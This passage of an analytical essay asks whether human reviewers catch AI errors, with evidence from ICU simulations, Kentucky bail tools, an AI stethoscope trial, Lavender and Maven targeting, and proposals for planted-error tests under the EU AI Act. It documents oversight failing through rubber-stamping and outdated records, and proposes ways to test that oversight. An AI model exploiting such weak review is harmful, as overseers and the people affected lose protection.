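| Nobody is harmed | Mistakes and delays have victims | Could go either way |
| The session lasts an hour or so | The work lasts for years | Usually too high |
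| The task or the system is unfamiliar | Staff know the work | Too low |

Knowing about a test helps people only if they can guess what it is about. Anthropic's software testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but most still approved a dangerous command. The intensive care doctors had a stronger hint, because the researchers told them that nobody had tested the AI on new patients. The doctors were also volunteers. Festor and colleagues recruited them partly through advertisements at a local hospital trust, and 21 percent had some experience of AI research. Such volunteers may be quicker than their colleagues to suspect an AI.

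Participants may be less careful in an exercise because their mistakes harm no one. Overriding the AI is also easier than on a ward, because a doctor who stops a dose in a simulation delays nobody's treatment and has no senior colleague asking why. This could raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

Boredom and misplaced trust have little time to develop in a short exercise. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and digital investigation. They concluded that as AI agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. This conclusion rests on expert opinion rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the low refusal rates among testers who had already seen many prompts.

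Exercises can also underrate people. In the Air Force's DASH exercises, for example, organisers chose problems outside the participants' usual training.

Exercise participants and staff may also have different beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Researchers often tell participants how accurate the AI is, whereas staff may have to guess. Walter cites a study by Fussey and Murray in which British police assumed that a facial recognition system correctly identified suspects at three times its actual rate. Officers who believed this would have little reason to look closely at a match.

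### When one recommendation in 100 is unsafe

The doctors in the intensive care simulation stopped 83 percent of unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of safe ones. One recommendation in three was unsafe, so most of their stops were justified. The result changes completely if the same doctors, with the same two rates, work with an AI that makes one unsafe recommendation in 100:

| Per 10,000 recommendations | One in three unsafe | One in 100 unsafe |
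|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations stopped | 2,767 | 83 |
| Safe recommendations stopped | 1,933 | 2,871 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 59% | 2.8% |

A doctor who reviewed 20 recommendations a day would stop about six of them. Over six working days, only about one of some 36 stops would be justified, and the rest would interrupt safe treatment. A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to intervene less.

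Suppose the doctor then became more reluctant to stop recommendations, until the false alarm rate fell from 29 to 2 percent. According to signal detection theory, a doctor with the same ability to tell safe doses from unsafe ones would catch only 29 percent of the unsafe ones, a drop of almost two-thirds in the hit rate. Even with the lower false alarm rate, only 13 percent of stops would be justified.

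Frequent intervention can be worthwhile even when few of the stops are justified. At the original rates, the doctors make about 35 unnecessary stops for every necessary one, so they still reduce harm overall if accepting an unsafe dose is more than 35 times as harmful as stopping a safe one. That is plausible if the unsafe dose could kill and the stop takes a few minutes. But the hospital would have to tell doctors that it expects this many unnecessary stops, and employ enough doctors to handle them.

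The false alarm rate might also be lower on a real ward, where stopping a dose interrupts someone's treatment. The calculation therefore can't predict how many doses hospital staff would stop.

### Judges who returned to their habits

Studies of real work can also show changes that take years. In 2011 Kentucky made a statistical risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision, in which a judge decides whether and on what terms to release a defendant before trial. Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million criminal cases.

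The law significantly changed how judges set bail, but pretrial release increased only slightly, and these changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. More defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial. The tool had no effect on racial disparities once Stevenson accounted for different trends between regions.

An exercise held soon after Kentucky's law took effect would probably have shown that the tool influenced judges, but it would have missed their later drift away from its advice. Users of coding agents, by contrast, tend to approve more as time passes. One explanation is that people settle into whatever takes least effort. Approving is easiest for a developer facing a prompt, but an experienced judge may find it easier to decide as before.

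It is unclear whether the drift was a mistake. The judges may have ignored useful advice, or they may have reacted sensibly to defendants who failed to return to court. Walter cites later work by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that incarceration would have been considerably lower, with no loss of public safety, if judges had followed algorithmic recommendations. The Kentucky study measured the tool's influence and its consequences, so it can't show how often judges spotted a wrong score. The child-welfare study in Pennsylvania comes closer to showing this.

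### The stethoscope in the drawer

Everyone in an exercise sees the AI's recommendation, but people at work may stop opening the program. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British family practices to receive an AI stethoscope or continue as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and its algorithms report any signs of three conditions, including a weakened heart.

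After 12 months, practices with the AI stethoscope had not detected more heart failure than the other practices. Their detection rate was 0.94 times as high, with a plausible range from 0.86 to 1.02. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently by the end. Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the device added steps to routine care and did not fit well with electronic records.

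Early news reports had been much more positive because patients examined with the device were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the statistician Thomas Lumley explains that this figure compares about half of the examined patients with apparently similar patients elsewhere. Doctors chose whom to examine, so this comparison was not randomised. The device may well help patients when doctors use it, but in the trial's randomised comparison, giving it to practices did not increase detection.

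About two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it. That rate may be acceptable for a quick check that leads to a blood test, but it means doctors who follow up the warnings will usually find no heart failure. The trial didn't measure whether this discouraged them, or how often they overrode a wrong result.

Use of other decision tools has also declined. In *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing*, family doctors described a program that helped them take patients off drugs that reduce stomach acid. Most stopped using it after the study, and one said, "we really only used the tool for the study". Some had learned its main message and no longer needed it. *Implementation and Evaluation of the Stroke Triage App Among Paramedics* reports that use of the app also fell after an early peak. Suspected strokes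 account for fewer than 5 percent of ambulance journeys, so paramedics had few occasions to use the app, and experienced staff saw it as an extra step.

### Approving targets in Gaza

People most want to know how reviewers behave in military targeting, but the public evidence is mostly testimony. Israeli intelligence reportedly used a system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on characteristics associated with militants. Fortune (2024) summarised accounts from intelligence officers but could not verify them. The officers said that the resulting list had as many as 37,000 names at one point, that the system was about 90 percent accurate, and that they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man.

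+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* puts the time spent checking each AI recommendation at about 20 seconds. Common Dreams, citing the magazine's reporting, quotes an officer who said that staff checked for machine errors at first but later relied on the machine. The officer said they had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

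If 90 percent accuracy meant that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. Confirming that a target was a man would not have shown whether he was a civilian, however long the officer spent on the check.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the military describes such software as a tool for managing intelligence that produces only correlations in data. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

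Analysts may not have followed the rule that they must examine each target, and accounts from a few unnamed officers can't establish what everyone did. Records of review times and rejected targets would be much better evidence than the rule or those accounts. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the main problem is the number of mistakes the commanders were willing to accept, and even a good exercise could miss it. An officer who approves a target at the permitted level of confidence is following the rules, so an exercise scored against those rules would count the approval as correct.

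### A school in Iran

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System extensively in its 2026 war against Iran. The program combines radar, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture and proposes ways to strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In a statement reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. He also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

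Cooper was talking about processing data, and his remark doesn't show how long anyone spent approving a target. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, goes further, arguing that human deliberation had been compressed "to the vanishing point". It notes that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and they may have reviewed these before the war began.

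On 28 February, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted the system too much. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

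Defense One (2026) argues that the Minab school strike shows that Maven moves faster than people can validate each step. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Semafor explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Those images showed walls and a separate entrance between the school and the military base. Officials cited in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) say some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

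These explanations are compatible. The record was wrong before any software read it, and haste may have made people less likely to look for newer evidence. A person's final approval adds little protection if they rely on the same outdated record as the AI. To test for this failure, an exercise would have to include an old record that both the AI and the reviewer see first, and a recent image that contradicts it. The exercise would then measure how many reviewers open the image when a hundred other targets are waiting.

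### Testing reviewers in live work

Institutions can test oversight during real work, without waiting for a disaster, by planting harmless errors. Airport security already does this. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags, then displays a message that the threat was fictional. A bank could add invented loan applications with bad recommendations, and a radiology department could add old scans with known outcomes. The institution must withdraw every planted case before anyone acts on it, so a hospital should not plant overdoses in a working drug pump.

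An office can test its staff with planted errors and still keep errors rare. Suppose it handles 1,200 recommendations a week and 12 are wrong. Planting six more errors a week raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1 to 1.5 percent and provides 50 test cases in a little over eight weeks. Managers should tell staff that tests take place but not when. Telling staff afterwards which errors were planted partly answers Bainbridge's objection that a higher failure rate destroys trust, because they learn that the AI did not make those mistakes.

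The institution should set a pass mark before it sees any results, since managers could otherwise declare almost any score good enough. It might expect 100 unsafe recommendations in every 10,000, accept missing 20 of them, and have enough staff to re-examine 500 stopped cases. Reviewers would then need to catch at least 80 percent of the unsafe recommendations and stop no more than about 4 percent of the safe ones. At their rates, the intensive care doctors would catch enough unsafe recommendations but stop far too many safe ones.

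The number of planted errors determines how much a pass means. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the chance of passing would be:

| True hit rate | With 10 planted errors | With 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Ten errors in an exercise are too few, because more than a third of teams well below the required level would pass. Fifty errors separate weak teams from strong ones much better, though a team exactly at the required level would still fail about four times in ten.

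Planted errors measure only the hit rate. To estimate the false alarm rate, senior staff would have to recheck a random sample of real decisions, which would also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors by their style, so the institution should keep adding new ones, ideally copied from the AI's real mistakes.

A pass also goes out of date, because an update may remove the faults that reviewers have learned to look for and introduce others. The institution should repeat the test after every significant change to the system. It should also repeat it at regular intervals when the system has not changed, because Kentucky's judges changed their behaviour without any new software.

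### Should European law require a test?

In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Walter proposed requiring oversight tests for high-risk systems as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The tests would show whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest tests would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the AI would have produced alone.

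The Parliament Magazine published a similar proposal that specified randomised controlled trials. Walter's brief would limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight after a failure, whereas the magazine article would keep a system out of use in its current form if reviewers could not prevent its biases. The magazine's rule is safer, because removing ineffective reviewers does not fix a harmful AI. The final Act mentions automation bias, which partly meets Walter's wish for the law to acknowledge the problem, but Articles 14 and 26 set no pass mark.

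Cost is an obvious objection. A trial with 89 participants making 28 decisions each, the medians in Wang and Baiocchi's review, would take about 415 hours of reviewers' time at ten minutes per decision. A large bank could afford that, but a small company might struggle, especially if it had to repeat the trial after every update. Several organisations using the same system could share the main trial and run smaller checks of their own, though this would make the results less certain.

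A provider could also inflate its exercise results by choosing its best reviewers, training them on the errors it expects, and giving them more time than any customer would allow. An independent body could reduce this risk by keeping the cases secret and recruiting ordinary staff from the organisations that will use the system. But a test before sale can't measure the workload at a hospital that buys the system a year later, so deployers would also need to run unannounced tests during live work.

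The most serious objection is that passing an exercise could give managers false assurance. A pass would apply to only one version of the system, one set of errors and one workload, but managers might treat it as proof that review works everywhere. A pass could also make a faulty system easier to adopt, as Green fears.

Failing an exercise is usually more informative than passing one. Reviewers who miss blatant errors with plenty of time are unlikely to catch subtle ones in a hurry, unless the test was confusing or unfamiliar. Those who pass may still do badly at work. A mandatory test is therefore useful as a minimum requirement. The law could treat a failure as grounds for keeping a system out of use, without accepting an old pass as a defence when an organisation's reviewers later miss an error.
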